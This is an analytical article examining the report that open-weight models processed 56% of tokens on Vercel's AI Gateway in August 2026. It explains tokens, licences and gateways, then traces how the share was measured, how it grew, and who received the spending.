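# The report that open-weight models process most AI tokens

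## What are open-weight models, tokens and AI gateways?

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the best-known commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the developer keeps the parameters and sells access. In September 2026 the news site TechCentral reported that open-weight models had processed the majority of AI tokens for the first time. A token is a piece of text, and companies count and bill the use of language models in tokens. The figure behind the report, 56%, covers only August 2026 and only Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from software applications to models from many developers. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, still cited the figure in late November as evidence of how quickly these models had caught on with businesses.

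### Tokens

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, tried this with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, whose list has about 100,000 entries. The sentence "Hello world!" turns into three tokens:

"Hello" + " world" + "!"

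The space belongs to the second token, and "World" with a capital letter has a different number. Rare words are split into several tokens: "flugelhorn" takes four (" fl", "ug", "el", "horn"), while "trumpet" takes one. When Cook ran an English word list through the same tokenizer, only 6,015 words fitted into a single token and 37,012 needed two. But those 6,015 are the words people use most, so ordinary prose needs fewer tokens per word than the list would suggest. The rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* is 100 tokens for about 75 words of English.

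Models split text into tokens differently, so the same page can take more tokens on one model than on another. OpenAI therefore warns that a lower price per token may not mean a lower bill for the same job. Comparing models by their share of tokens requires the same caution, because a model that splits text more finely or writes at greater length gets a larger share for the same work.

Input tokens are everything the application sends to the model, and output tokens are everything the model generates. Output can include "reasoning tokens", which some models generate while working out an answer. The user doesn't see them as part of the answer but pays for them as output. Cached input is text that the application sends again after the model has processed it in an earlier request. Providers usually charge a lower rate for it.

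Applications send the same text repeatedly because a model, on its own, keeps nothing from one request to the next. Suppose a shop has a help page where a model answers customers. The shop's instructions to the model run to 2,000 tokens, a customer's question to 30 and the answer to 150. If the customer then asks a follow-up of 20 tokens, the application has to send the instructions, the first question, the first answer and the new question, which total 2,200 tokens. Of those, 2,030 repeat the first request's input, and the provider can bill them as cached. The customer has typed only 50 tokens, but the total count is already more than 4,000. These numbers are invented, but the proportions aren't unusual.

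An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search or a database and rereading its earlier work. Each step is a new request that usually includes the history of the steps before it, so agents can use many more tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that in April 2026, 22.2% of the requests on its gateway ended with a call to a tool, and those requests accounted for 58.9% of the tokens. On average, they used about five times as many tokens as requests without a tool call. Vercel gives this ratio as about 2.6, but that is the ratio to the average for all requests.

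### Weights, and what a download permits

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine what it does with any input. A model often has billions of them, and training adjusts their values. They are the expensive part of a model to produce, and they can be stored in a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. No ordinary laptop has enough memory to run it, but some models with fewer than a billion parameters can run on a phone.

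Anyone with the file and the right hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. They can modify it, most often through fine-tuning, which means training it further on their own examples. They can also set up servers and sell access to the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after their release.

Even when a use is technically possible, the licence may not allow it. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025 under Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software. The only condition Moonshot added was that businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" in their product. The licence for K3 is stricter. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot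 before using K3 commercially if its revenue and that of its affiliates total more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* identifies this requirement as the new element. Even so, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, another gateway, when the weights came out.

A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights, though the developer can allow other companies to run it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* lists three companies that serve Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 5: Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon need Anthropic's permission to do so, whereas any company can download an open-weight model under a permissive licence and serve it without asking the developer.

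### Why open-weight is not the same as open source

News reports often call open-weight models "open source", and Vercel's index uses both "OSS models" (for open-source software) and "open-weights families". The two terms mean different things. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, has the best claim to define the difference.

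Its Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The organisation argues that people only have those freedoms with a machine-learning system if they get what they need to change it properly. They need the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

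Under this last requirement, a developer may hold back training data that it cannot share, as long as it describes the data fully, explains how it collected and filtered them, and says where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The definition is therefore a bit more lenient than *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) suggests when it calls the training data a key element.

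Even so, hardly any releases meet the definition. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the browser maker, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. The ten criteria Mozilla prints next to this result are a little confusing, because they come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data. Meeting the requirement is possible, though, and Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

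A model can have an open source licence without being open source itself. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but that they don't necessarily meet its definition of open source AI. A licence can only give people rights over what the developer has published. If the training data and code stay private, users can run and adjust the model, but they can't rebuild it or fully audit what went into it.

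Someone who wants to sell access to a model mainly needs the weights, the software to run them and a licence that allows it. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate word for the models in the 56% figure, and Moonshot also uses it for K3.

### The path of a request

Suppose that the shop's help page runs on Kimi K3 and reaches it through a gateway. An AI gateway is a service that gives an application one connection and one bill for many different models. When a customer asks a question, this is roughly what happens:

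1. The shop's application sends the gateway the text (instructions, conversation so far, new question), the name of the model it wants, and a key that identifies the shop's account.
2. The gateway checks the key and the account. Vercel, for instance, refuses a request from a team that has no credit left.
3. The gateway picks a host, which is a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. If that host returns an error, the gateway tries another. About 3.5% of requests on Vercel's gateway succeed only after a second attempt of this kind.
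4. The host splits the text into tokens, runs the model and sends back the answer, along with a count of the tokens.
5. The gateway passes the answer to the shop's application, charges the shop's account and records the transaction.

The weights stay on the host's machines, and neither the shop nor its customer downloads them. This is normal for open-weight models on a gateway, even though much of the case for open weights is about people running models themselves. The shop could do that too if it bought or rented suitable servers, but it would then have no need to send its tokens through a gateway. For the shop, using K3 this way is much like using a closed model, because it sends text to somebody else's computer and pays by the token.

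The host counts the tokens first. According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenRouter receives the total from the provider (its word for a host), calculates the cost and deducts it from credits that the customer bought in advance. Vercel also sells credits. Both companies charge the host's list price without a markup, and OpenRouter makes its money from a fee on credit purchases. Customers who already have an account with a host can instead use what Vercel's *AI Gateway Pricing* calls "Bring Your Own Key". The host then bills them directly, but their requests still pass through the gateway, which can record the tokens.

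A conversation passes through the systems of both the gateway and the host, so who can read it depends on what each of them keeps. Vercel's *AI Gateway FAQ* says the gateway deletes prompts and answers as soon as the request is complete and keeps only metadata, such as the model, host, number of tokens and cost. OpenRouter does not store the text by default either, but it has more exceptions. It screens requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags. It also sorts a small sample of prompts into anonymous categories for its statistics, and on some routes it or the host may keep text to prevent abuse. Other gateways keep more. For example, Cloudflare's *Logging* describes logs that are on by default and can include both the prompt and the response.

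However, a gateway's promise about data covers only the gateway. Each host has its own policy, and OpenRouter lets customers avoid hosts that may train on their data. By default, Vercel ignores hosts' retention policies when routing requests, so a shop that wants its customers' questions deleted everywhere has to turn on a setting. Moonshot, which trained the model, receives a request only if the gateway picks Moonshot's own servers.

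### Vercel and OpenRouter

Vercel is an American company that hosts websites and web applications. Software running anywhere can use its gateway, but the customers are mainly teams building products for other people. The production index draws on more than 200,000 such teams. In April 2026, consumer products accounted for 62.6% of the tokens and business products for 29.7%, and the rest were unclassified. Vercel presents the index as a view of AI in production, meaning finished applications with real users rather than tests and experiments.

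OpenRouter also serves developers and offers plans for large companies, as well as catering to individuals who want to try out models. It has a chat room where people can talk to a model without writing code, and free versions of many models, limited to 50 requests a day for people who have bought few or no credits. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. Gillin gives the price as $7.5 billion.

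Both companies publish model rankings based on the requests they handle. The rankings don't include requests sent directly to a developer's own service or to a server in the customer's building.

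## What exactly was reported, and how was it measured?

The headline of Kitson's (2026) TechCentral article, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, refers to AI tokens in general, but in the first sentence Kitson writes that open-weight models account for most AI use "via Vercel's AI Gateway". These models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 13% in April.

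Vercel's claim is more cautious than the headline, but it still says that its traffic shows "what AI usage actually looks like in today's enterprise", which is a broad claim to base on one company's customers. Its gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, while OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in a single week of November.

### From Vercel's index to the headline

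The 56% figure comes from Vercel's September index, "Open-weight models take 56% of token volume, Astra doubles Fable 5.1 spend". The index probably came out between 16 and 18 September, because it has data up to the 16th and a Vercel post dated the 18th, *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, links to it. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported the figure on 22 September in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and TechCentral followed on the 28th. The name of a Dutch trade publication, Emerce, appears at the foot of TechCentral's article, so the text probably started there. None of these outlets counted any tokens, so all their reports rest on Vercel's one measurement.

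The index also mixes two periods, and Kitson moves between them from one paragraph to the next. The 56% figure covers all of August, but the second half of the title compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, two models that only reached the gateway in September.

"For the first time" refers to Vercel's own records. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards*, the daily data are complete only from 1 October 2025. The open-weight share was still below 10% that December, and August was the first month with a majority in the eleven-month series.

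The figure was still news because good data on business use had been hard to find. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that people used to judge open-weight models by downloads, experiments and benchmarks. Those showed that developers were interested, but less clearly whether companies would build finished products on the models. A gateway can at least count what its customers' applications send.

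### A month's share and a day's record

Before the index appeared, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, had reported open-weight shares of 53.9% for 11 August and 62% for 22 August. Vaughan-Nichols quotes Rauch's LinkedIn post calling the latter a "record day" for open-weight models. These daily figures don't conflict with the monthly 56%, which is all of August's open-weight tokens divided by all of August's tokens, so busy days count for more than quiet ones.

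A record day may reflect the day of the week rather than customers changing models. 22 August was a Saturday and 11 August was a Tuesday. Fewer people work on Saturdays, but consumer apps keep running, and in July the Chinese lab DeepSeek had made its biggest gains over Google in consumer-facing work. If office work with closed models drops off at the weekend, the open-weight share goes up. This may not have happened on the 22nd, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a record day as typical.

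Something similar happened in July. The State of AI's *Open Source Is Winning the Token War* repeated a TechCrunch report from early that month that DeepSeek had taken first place on Vercel's gateway, with over a third of the tokens. For July as a whole, Vercel's August index, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), put DeepSeek second with a quarter of the tokens, behind Anthropic with 29.8%. The early figure was probably for a single day, since Vercel's leaderboard shows the most recent day by default.

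### How Vercel counts tokens and spending

According to the measurement notes at the end of the August index, volume counts all tokens that pass through the gateway. Vercel presents the index as a picture of finished products, but the notes don't mention any step that removes tests or experiments. They also don't separate input from output. Text that an application sends repeatedly, like the shop's help page in the example, presumably counts every time.

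This means a model can gain token share without getting more requests. Requests to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which arrived in July, contained about twelve times as many tokens as requests to its predecessor, K2.5, because developers used K3 for long agent tasks.

Vercel estimates spending by valuing every request at the published list price of the lab that made the model, because it doesn't see what teams that bring their own keys pay. The figures therefore don't reflect discounts that large customers have negotiated, or any difference between the lab's price and the price of another host that runs the same open-weight model.

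It is also unclear how Vercel prices cached input. Databricks, a data company that publishes an index from its own gateway, says it uses the lower cached rate, but Vercel's notes mention only the list price. None of this affects the 56%, but it does affect the 14% of spending usually reported alongside it.

The price per token is total spending divided by total tokens, so it can fall because AI companies cut their prices or because customers move to cheaper models. Kitson reports that it fell by 23.2% in August. In July it fell by 13.6%, entirely because customers moved to cheaper models. Vercel calculated that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models.

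A note in Vercel's June index, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), says that figures for earlier months may change "as data completes", and the July index repeats this. In August the wording became "as methodology is updated", which allows Vercel to change how it counts, whereas the earlier wording only allowed for late data.

At least one figure changed. April's open-weight share was 11% in both the July and August indexes, but 13% by the time of Kitson's article. I think the most likely reason is a change in which models count as open-weight, though other reasons are possible. Late data are an unlikely explanation, because the figure was still 11% in the August index, more than three months after April ended.

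### Which models count as open-weight

Vercel measures open-weight use in two ways, according to its July index, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). It calculates shares of tokens and spending by provider, counting only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese labs that serve their own models on the gateway. It calculates the number of business customers using open-weight models by model, counting any open-weight model on any host, so that figure also covers Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

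Vercel rightly calls the first method conservative. Suppose the shop from the earlier example sends a question to Kimi K3. If the gateway routes it to Moonshot's own servers, the tokens count as open-weight. If it routes it to another host, they apparently don't, even though the weights are the same. The method also counts tokens for Gemma and GPT-OSS as closed.

The August index still used the four labs. Kitson's article doesn't list the labs behind the 56% in the September index, but the change in April's figure suggests that the list may have grown. The most important possible addition is StepFun, another Chinese developer, whose open-weight model Step 3.7 Flash ranked second on the gateway in August.

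If Vercel did widen the definition, part of the rise from 36% in July to 56% in August could come from counting more models. The July figures put a limit on how large that part could be. Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8%, Google 10.7% and the four open-weight labs 36%, which leaves just under 11% for everyone else. Even if all of those remaining tokens had gone to open-weight models, July's share would have been about 47%, and August would still have brought a rise of 9 points. (Gemma and GPT-OSS could push July a little higher, if Vercel counts them under Google and OpenAI.)

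The April figures allow a more realistic guess. The wider definition may have added 2 points to the share in April. If it also added 2 points in July, the July share becomes 38% and the rise is 18 points. If it instead raised the July share by the same proportion as in April, the July share becomes about 43% and the rise is 13 or 14 points. Most of the growth would be real in both cases.

The classification of Step 3.7 Flash could determine whether open-weight models had a majority in August. In July, the most-used model had nearly a fifth of all tokens, 70% more than the next one, which therefore had about 11%. If Step 3.7 Flash also had about 11% in August and the 56% includes it, the other open-weight models had only about 45%, so there would have been no majority under Vercel's old definition. If the 56% excludes that 11%, the true open-weight share was closer to 67%.

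Either way, open-weight models in the ordinary sense of the term processed more than half of the gateway's tokens in August. The size of the jump from July is less certain. Vaughan-Nichols gives July's share as 36%, the same as in the August index. If that share was recalculated for the September index, any change in definition made almost no difference to July's figure. If it was carried over from the August index, the comparison may use a wide definition for August and a narrow one for July.

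### Tokens, teams and the value of the work

Open-weight models can process most tokens without being used by most teams. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* also rank models by the share of teams that used them at least once, and the result is very different from the ranking by tokens. Between mid-August and mid-November 2026, Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and scores for software to act on, led with 19.0% of teams, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 15.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 with 15.4%. The top ten contained no model from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun, so none of their models reached more than about 7% of teams. Yet the open-weight share of tokens kept growing in this period, and reached over 70% in October according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

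These figures are for single models, so the share of teams that used any open-weight model must be higher. In June, roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used one, when open-weight models already processed 29% of the tokens.

A small number of heavy customers could produce this pattern. For example, a gateway might have 1,000 teams, of which 990 each send a million tokens a month to closed models and ten each send 126 million to open-weight models. The open-weight share would then be 56%, although only 1% of the teams use those models. If two of the ten switched to closed models, the open-weight majority would disappear.

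Vercel's real numbers are surely less extreme. Thousands of teams used more than 10 million tokens in each of June and July, and three in four of those teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. So many teams were switching, though not all of them towards open-weight models. Outsiders can't tell how concentrated the open-weight tokens are among customers, because Vercel publishes percentages but never volumes or customer names.

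Token counts are also a poor measure of what the work was worth. A token in a chat with a virtual companion counts the same as one in a company's accounts. In June, agents doing back-office work used 5% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14% of its spending, presumably because customers chose more expensive models for jobs where mistakes are more serious. Spending is a better guide to how much customers care about a task, but it doesn't measure value either, since a cheap model may do useful work well.

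### Vercel's interest and its open data

Vercel has a commercial reason to publish figures like these. Its gateway is more useful to customers who often change models than to those who always use the same lab, since they can connect to that lab directly. The August index describes switching models on the gateway as "a one-line change", and a monthly report in which the rankings keep changing is good advertising for that feature.

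This is a reason to look closely at which figures Vercel puts in its titles, but there's no sign that it has distorted the figures themselves. According to the same reports, Anthropic received more than 60% of spending in every month measured, which gives customers little reason to leave Anthropic.

Vercel also lets other people check some of its work. Vercel's *Access and share AI Gateway leaderboard data* announced that anyone may download, reuse and adapt the data behind the leaderboards, including commercially, if they give credit. Each row has a date, a model or lab, and its percentage of requests, tokens or spending. One row lists Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 23.9% of text tokens on 10 May 2026.

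Someone could use these data to add up the August shares of the four original labs, with and without StepFun, and see which total is closer to 56%. The result would be approximate because, without daily volumes, every day would have to count equally. If both total use and the open-weight share grew during August, this simple average would be somewhat lower than Vercel's monthly figure. The data also come from Vercel's own records, so someone could check its definitions and arithmetic but not the original token counts.

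## How did the share grow, and has it lasted?

Most of the rise on Vercel's gateway happened between April and September 2026. In the table, the December share comes from Vaughan-Nichols, the April to July shares and growth rates come from Vercel's monthly indexes, and the August share comes from Kitson. The last share comes from heise online's report on the October index and is most likely for September, the month that index covers.

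| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Growth in all tokens that month | Open-weight models that arrived or took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | under 10% | – | – |
| April 2026 | 11%, later 13% | – | – |
| May | at least 17% | 20% | DeepSeek V4 |
| June | 29% | 29% | GLM 5.2 |
| July | 36% | 59% | Kimi K3 |
| August | 56% | – | Step 3.7 Flash |
| September | over 70% | – | – |

The May figure of 17% of tokens is a minimum because it covers only DeepSeek. The other open-weight labs had about 10% in April and 6% in June, so the full share in May was probably around 25%. If so, the share jumped in May, rose more slowly in June and July, and jumped again in August and September.

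### The releases behind each step

In April, the open-weight models on the gateway came mainly from MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel said their model families rotated through consumer apps and software building, where customers pay least per token. MiniMax had 10% of the tokens in software building. DeepSeek, which would soon dominate the open-weight group, had less than 1% of the gateway's tokens.

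Then DeepSeek introduced its V4 models. Vercel reported in its June index that they processed 17% of all tokens in May. DeepSeek's share grew to 22.6% in June and a quarter in July. Most of this came from V4 Flash, the cheapest model in the series. In July it processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens, about three-quarters of DeepSeek's total and more than all of Google's models combined.

Z.ai's GLM 5.2 reached the gateway on 16 June. Vercel reports that the model's daily tokens grew about fifty-fold by the end of the month and that it ranked eleventh in the final week. But it arrived too late to account for much of June's 29%. DeepSeek alone contributed 22.6 points, which left just over 6 for Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot together.

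Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3's daily tokens tripled between the launch week and the last week of July, and Moonshot's total more than quadrupled over the month. By the final week, K3 had 82% of Kimi tokens, while use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. Vercel concludes that the demand was "new rather than diverted", but the figures show only that K3 took little work from older Kimi models. Teams could have moved work to K3 from models made by Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek.

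The open-weight share rose by 7 points in July, but DeepSeek's share rose by only 2 or 3, so the other three labs produced most of the gain. K3 and GLM 5.2 are the most likely causes.

The 20-point jump in August is harder to divide among its possible causes. August was the first full month in which K3 was available, and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash rose to second place on the gateway. Some of the jump may also come from a change in which models Vercel counts as open-weight. Most of the jump had happened by 11 August, when Vercel's chief executive reported a daily share of 53.9%.

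StepFun may have started growing before August. In June, everyone other than Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the four original open-weight labs had less than 5% of the tokens. In July, this group had nearly 11%, and its tokens more than tripled from the month before. Vercel's July figures don't break the group down, but StepFun is an obvious candidate for the growth because its model ranked second in August.

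### What happened to Google's lead

Google had the largest share of tokens in April, at 38%, because of Gemini Flash, a cheap closed model. So cheap models were already processing the most tokens before DeepSeek V4 arrived.

April was also an unusually good month for Google. Its share of spending on the gateway rose from 8% in March to 21% in April as customers used more Gemini Flash. Vercel warned at the time that Google's position depended on a single product. Most accounts measure Google's fall from that April peak.

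Google's share was down to 24% in June and 10.7% in July. The biggest change was in personal assistants, where Google had 57% of the tokens in June. Its share of them fell by more than half in July, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Vercel writes that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. That may be true of personal assistants, and it fits the whole gateway from April to July, when Google lost about 27 percentage points and DeepSeek gained about 24. It doesn't fit the whole gateway in July alone, when Google lost 13 points and DeepSeek gained no more than 3.

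xAI, the developer of the closed Grok models, lost ground too. It had 10% of the tokens in April and less than 5% in June. Vercel's May index had explained xAI's success by its low prices and predicted that any lab matching them could take its place.

### A smaller share of more tokens

A model's share can fall while its use grows. Suppose the gateway processed 100 tokens in June, of which 29 went to open-weight models and 71 to closed ones. In July the total grew by 59%, to 159. Open-weight models received 36% of that, or 57 tokens, and closed models the other 102. Open-weight use almost doubled, but closed use also grew by about 43%, even though its share fell from 71% to 64%.

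Multiplying Vercel's monthly growth rates together extends the same method to a longer period. The next table sets April's total tokens at 100.

| | April | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 100 | 155 | 246 |
| Open-weight models | 11 | 45 | 89 |
| Closed models | 89 | 110 | 158 |
| Google | 38 | 37 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 26 | 50 | 73 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 16 | 32 |

These are estimates from rounded figures in different editions. With the later figure of 13% for April, open-weight use would have grown about sevenfold by July instead of eightfold.

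Between April and June, Google lost 14 points of share but hardly any tokens, because total use of the gateway grew. Its tokens then fell by about 29% in July. Anthropic's share changed very little over the whole period, but it processed almost three times as many tokens in July as in April. Until July, then, the growth of open-weight models was mostly additional use, and Google was the only one of the three big closed labs whose token count fell.

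This may have changed in August. Closed models' share fell from 64% to 44%, so they processed fewer tokens than in July unless the total grew by at least 45% (64 ÷ 44 = 1.45). Kitson gives no figure for total growth that month. If the gateway's total grew by 59% again, closed use rose by about 9%. If it grew by 29%, as in June, closed use fell by about 11%.

Closed models probably processed fewer tokens on Vercel's gateway in September than in July. Their share in September was 30% or less, so the gateway's total would have had to grow by at least 47% from August for them to match their August count. For them to match their July count, the total would have had to grow by a factor of more than 2.1 from July to September. It grew by a factor of 2.05 between May and July, so even at that very fast pace closed models would have processed slightly fewer tokens. The main reason for doubt is the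 possible change of definition, since a higher open-weight share in July would mean closed models had a smaller July count to match.

On OpenRouter, the larger gateway, use of closed models grew nearly fifteenfold in a year, even though their share of tokens fell by more than two-thirds. In the week of 1 December 2025, closed models processed 69% of OpenRouter's 5.4 trillion tokens, or about 3.7 trillion. In the week of 23 November 2026, they processed only 22%, but the total had risen to 250 trillion, so their portion was about 55 trillion.

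### How long a model keeps its traffic

A lead built on a few releases could disappear as fast as it came, because customers replace models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports Vercel's finding that most traffic runs on models less than two months old and that a model now has a half-life of six weeks, meaning its traffic halves in that time. At that rate, a model would have a quarter of its traffic left after twelve weeks and about 6% after twenty-four.

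The two findings are consistent. If new models arrive steadily and each loses half its traffic every six weeks, about 63% of traffic at any time will go to models less than two months old. Real models don't follow this pattern exactly. K3's traffic, for instance, grew for weeks at first.

Turnover also seems to have sped up. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that hadn't been on the gateway six months earlier. Under the same simple assumptions, that would mean a half-life of about eleven weeks, nearly twice the figure Cawley reports in November.

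One reason is the number of new models. AI Founders' *Vercel's Virtual Models Free You From the Lab* (2026) reports that about ten a week were added to Vercel's gateway over the previous 90 days, or roughly 130 in total. Most will never attract much traffic, but customers looking for something better or cheaper always have new ones to test.

Large customers can also move work between models without setting up anything new, because they already have many connected. In May, according to Vercel, most applications with at least a million requests divided them among eleven or more models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models.

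Vercel has since made switching even easier with a feature called virtual models. It lets developers write a placeholder name in an application's code instead of the name of a particular model, so the team can change models without editing the code. AI Founders approve of the idea but point out that the placeholder only works on Vercel's gateway, so teams depend less on the labs but more on Vercel. Because a replacement may behave differently, they also advise teams to specify the exact model they tested, which would make switching a little slower.

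Old models stay in use, mostly for small jobs. In late October 2025, Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most-used model on the gateway, with 24% of the tokens, according to Aigazine's *Anthropic's Claude models dominate AI usage as OpenAI and Google trail*. About a year later, 10.2% of teams still used it, and Vercel's leaderboards show it as the main model for 3.7%. It had long since lost first place by tokens to a Google model and then to DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

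### Does the lead belong to a few models or to open weights?

So far, customers who left one popular open-weight model have usually moved to another, so the open-weight lead does not seem to depend on any single model. The labs that had nearly all the open-weight tokens in April fell from 10% of the gateway to about 6% in June, but DeepSeek's growth nearly tripled the total open-weight share. In July those labs recovered with new models while DeepSeek kept growing. StepFun then reached second place in August.

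The same thing happens within a single lab. GLM 5.2 took 76% of its family's tokens in June, though it was available for only the second half of the month. Closed models also replace each other quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had most of the Sonnet family's traffic by its first full month. Kitson reports that nine in ten of the teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back in August, and that more of them turned to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Fast turnover therefore favours whichever side, open or closed, keeps releasing models that customers want.

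Figures from later in the autumn suggest that open-weight models still had the majority. On OpenRouter, they processed 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later. OpenRouter has different customers from Vercel, so this doesn't prove that the open-weight share on Vercel also held. By late November, more than two half-lives had passed since the August majority. If models on OpenRouter lose traffic at about the rate Vercel found, the most popular models in August could account for only a small part of that 78%.

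DeepSeek still accounts for most of the open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway, with 78% in June and about 70% in July. If all of its July customers had used closed models instead, the open-weight share would have been 11%, the same as the figure first published for April.

The share depends on a continuing supply of new open-weight releases, because customers don't stay with old models for long. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others kept their next models closed, hosts could go on serving the existing ones, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. But much of the traffic would probably move elsewhere within a few months.

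That supply has broadened. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported in October that the French company Mistral had announced Large 4, a model that equalled the Chinese ones, and that the American company Reflection AI had released an open-weight model of similar quality. Good models may not attract much traffic, but if customers adopt ones like these, the open-weight share will depend less on the decisions of a few Chinese labs.

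Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expects the share to keep growing. In the post about August's record day, which Vaughan-Nichols quotes, Rauch argues that large companies have only begun to adopt open-weight models and that many programming tools still have to be adapted to work with any model. These changes could plausibly bring further growth, but tools that work with any model could also speed up a return to closed models if closed labs offered a better deal.

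### Have cheap closed models won any of it back?

Closed labs also compete for high-volume work, and OpenAI had some success in July. Its tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly doubled that month, and 85% of the increase came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in the GPT-5 family. GPT-5-Nano's growth equaled about 8.5% of the whole gateway's June tokens, compared with about 17% for DeepSeek, the most successful open-weight lab.

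GPT-5-Nano's growth slightly lowered the open-weight share. Without those extra tokens, open-weight models would have had about 38% in July instead of 36%. If customers had sent all those tokens to open-weight models, the share would have been about 41%.

By September, cheap models were processing most of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway. Between 4 and 16 September, two of its more expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens. Kitson reports that the cheaper Luna and Nano processed more than twice as many, so they had over half of the total.

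Anthropic entered this competition later. In July its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of that average and V4 Flash a sixteenth. Customers who wanted a very cheap model had to use another company's. Rike and Buchanan report that in early October Anthropic announced Haiku 5.5 and cut its price by 90% to match Luna.

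Vercel also ranks models by the share of teams that use them as their main model, the one a team sends the most tokens to. Between mid-August and mid-November, Haiku 5.5 was the main model for 6.5% of teams, although it was available for less than half of that period. GPT-6 Luna was the main model for 5.1%. Eight of the nine models in this ranking came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the ninth was the specialised model Jev. None came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun.

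Cheap closed models are clearly popular, but many of those teams may be small, so the ranking can't show whether these models took much volume from open-weight ones.

Vercel's figure of over 70% probably dates from before Haiku 5.5, so it can't show the effect of the price cut either. OpenRouter's November figures date from after the cut, and they show no recovery in the closed models' share. Between the weeks of 9 and 23 November, closed models' usage rose 12%, from about 49 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, while open-weight models' usage rose 47%, from about 133 trillion to 195 trillion.

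A reversal would require a large but not unprecedented shift. If open-weight use stayed the same, closed models starting from a 30% share would need to process about 2.3 times as many tokens to catch up. OpenAI's tokens on Vercel's gateway nearly doubled in July alone.

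## Who gets the money when open-weight models get the tokens?

In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of the spending. Anthropic received 64%. Kitson reports that Anthropic's share of spending has been at least 61% every month since December, when open-weight models processed less than a tenth of the tokens.

The next table shows how spending was divided. The August shares come from Kitson and the earlier ones from Vercel's indexes. The last row shows the average price per token, calculated from the growth rates for tokens and spending, with April set at 100.

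| | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61% | 65% | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| Open-weight models | under 4% | under 4% | under 4% | 8.6% | 14% |
| Everyone else | at least 35% | at least 31% | at least 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Average price per token | 100 | 119 | 117 | 101 | 78 |

The share of spending that open-weight models gained came from OpenAI, Google and smaller labs, not from Anthropic. Google lost the most in July. Vercel notes that almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had picked up much of Google's work in personal assistants. DeepSeek's tokens are so cheap that a large amount of work can move there with little effect on the spending figures.

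The labs that trained the open-weight models don't necessarily receive all of the 14%. If the shop with the help page uses Kimi K3 on another company's servers, it pays that host, and Moonshot earns money only if it has an agreement with the host. Until at least July, Vercel counted only labs that served their own models, so the money it counted went to the labs.

### What an average token costs

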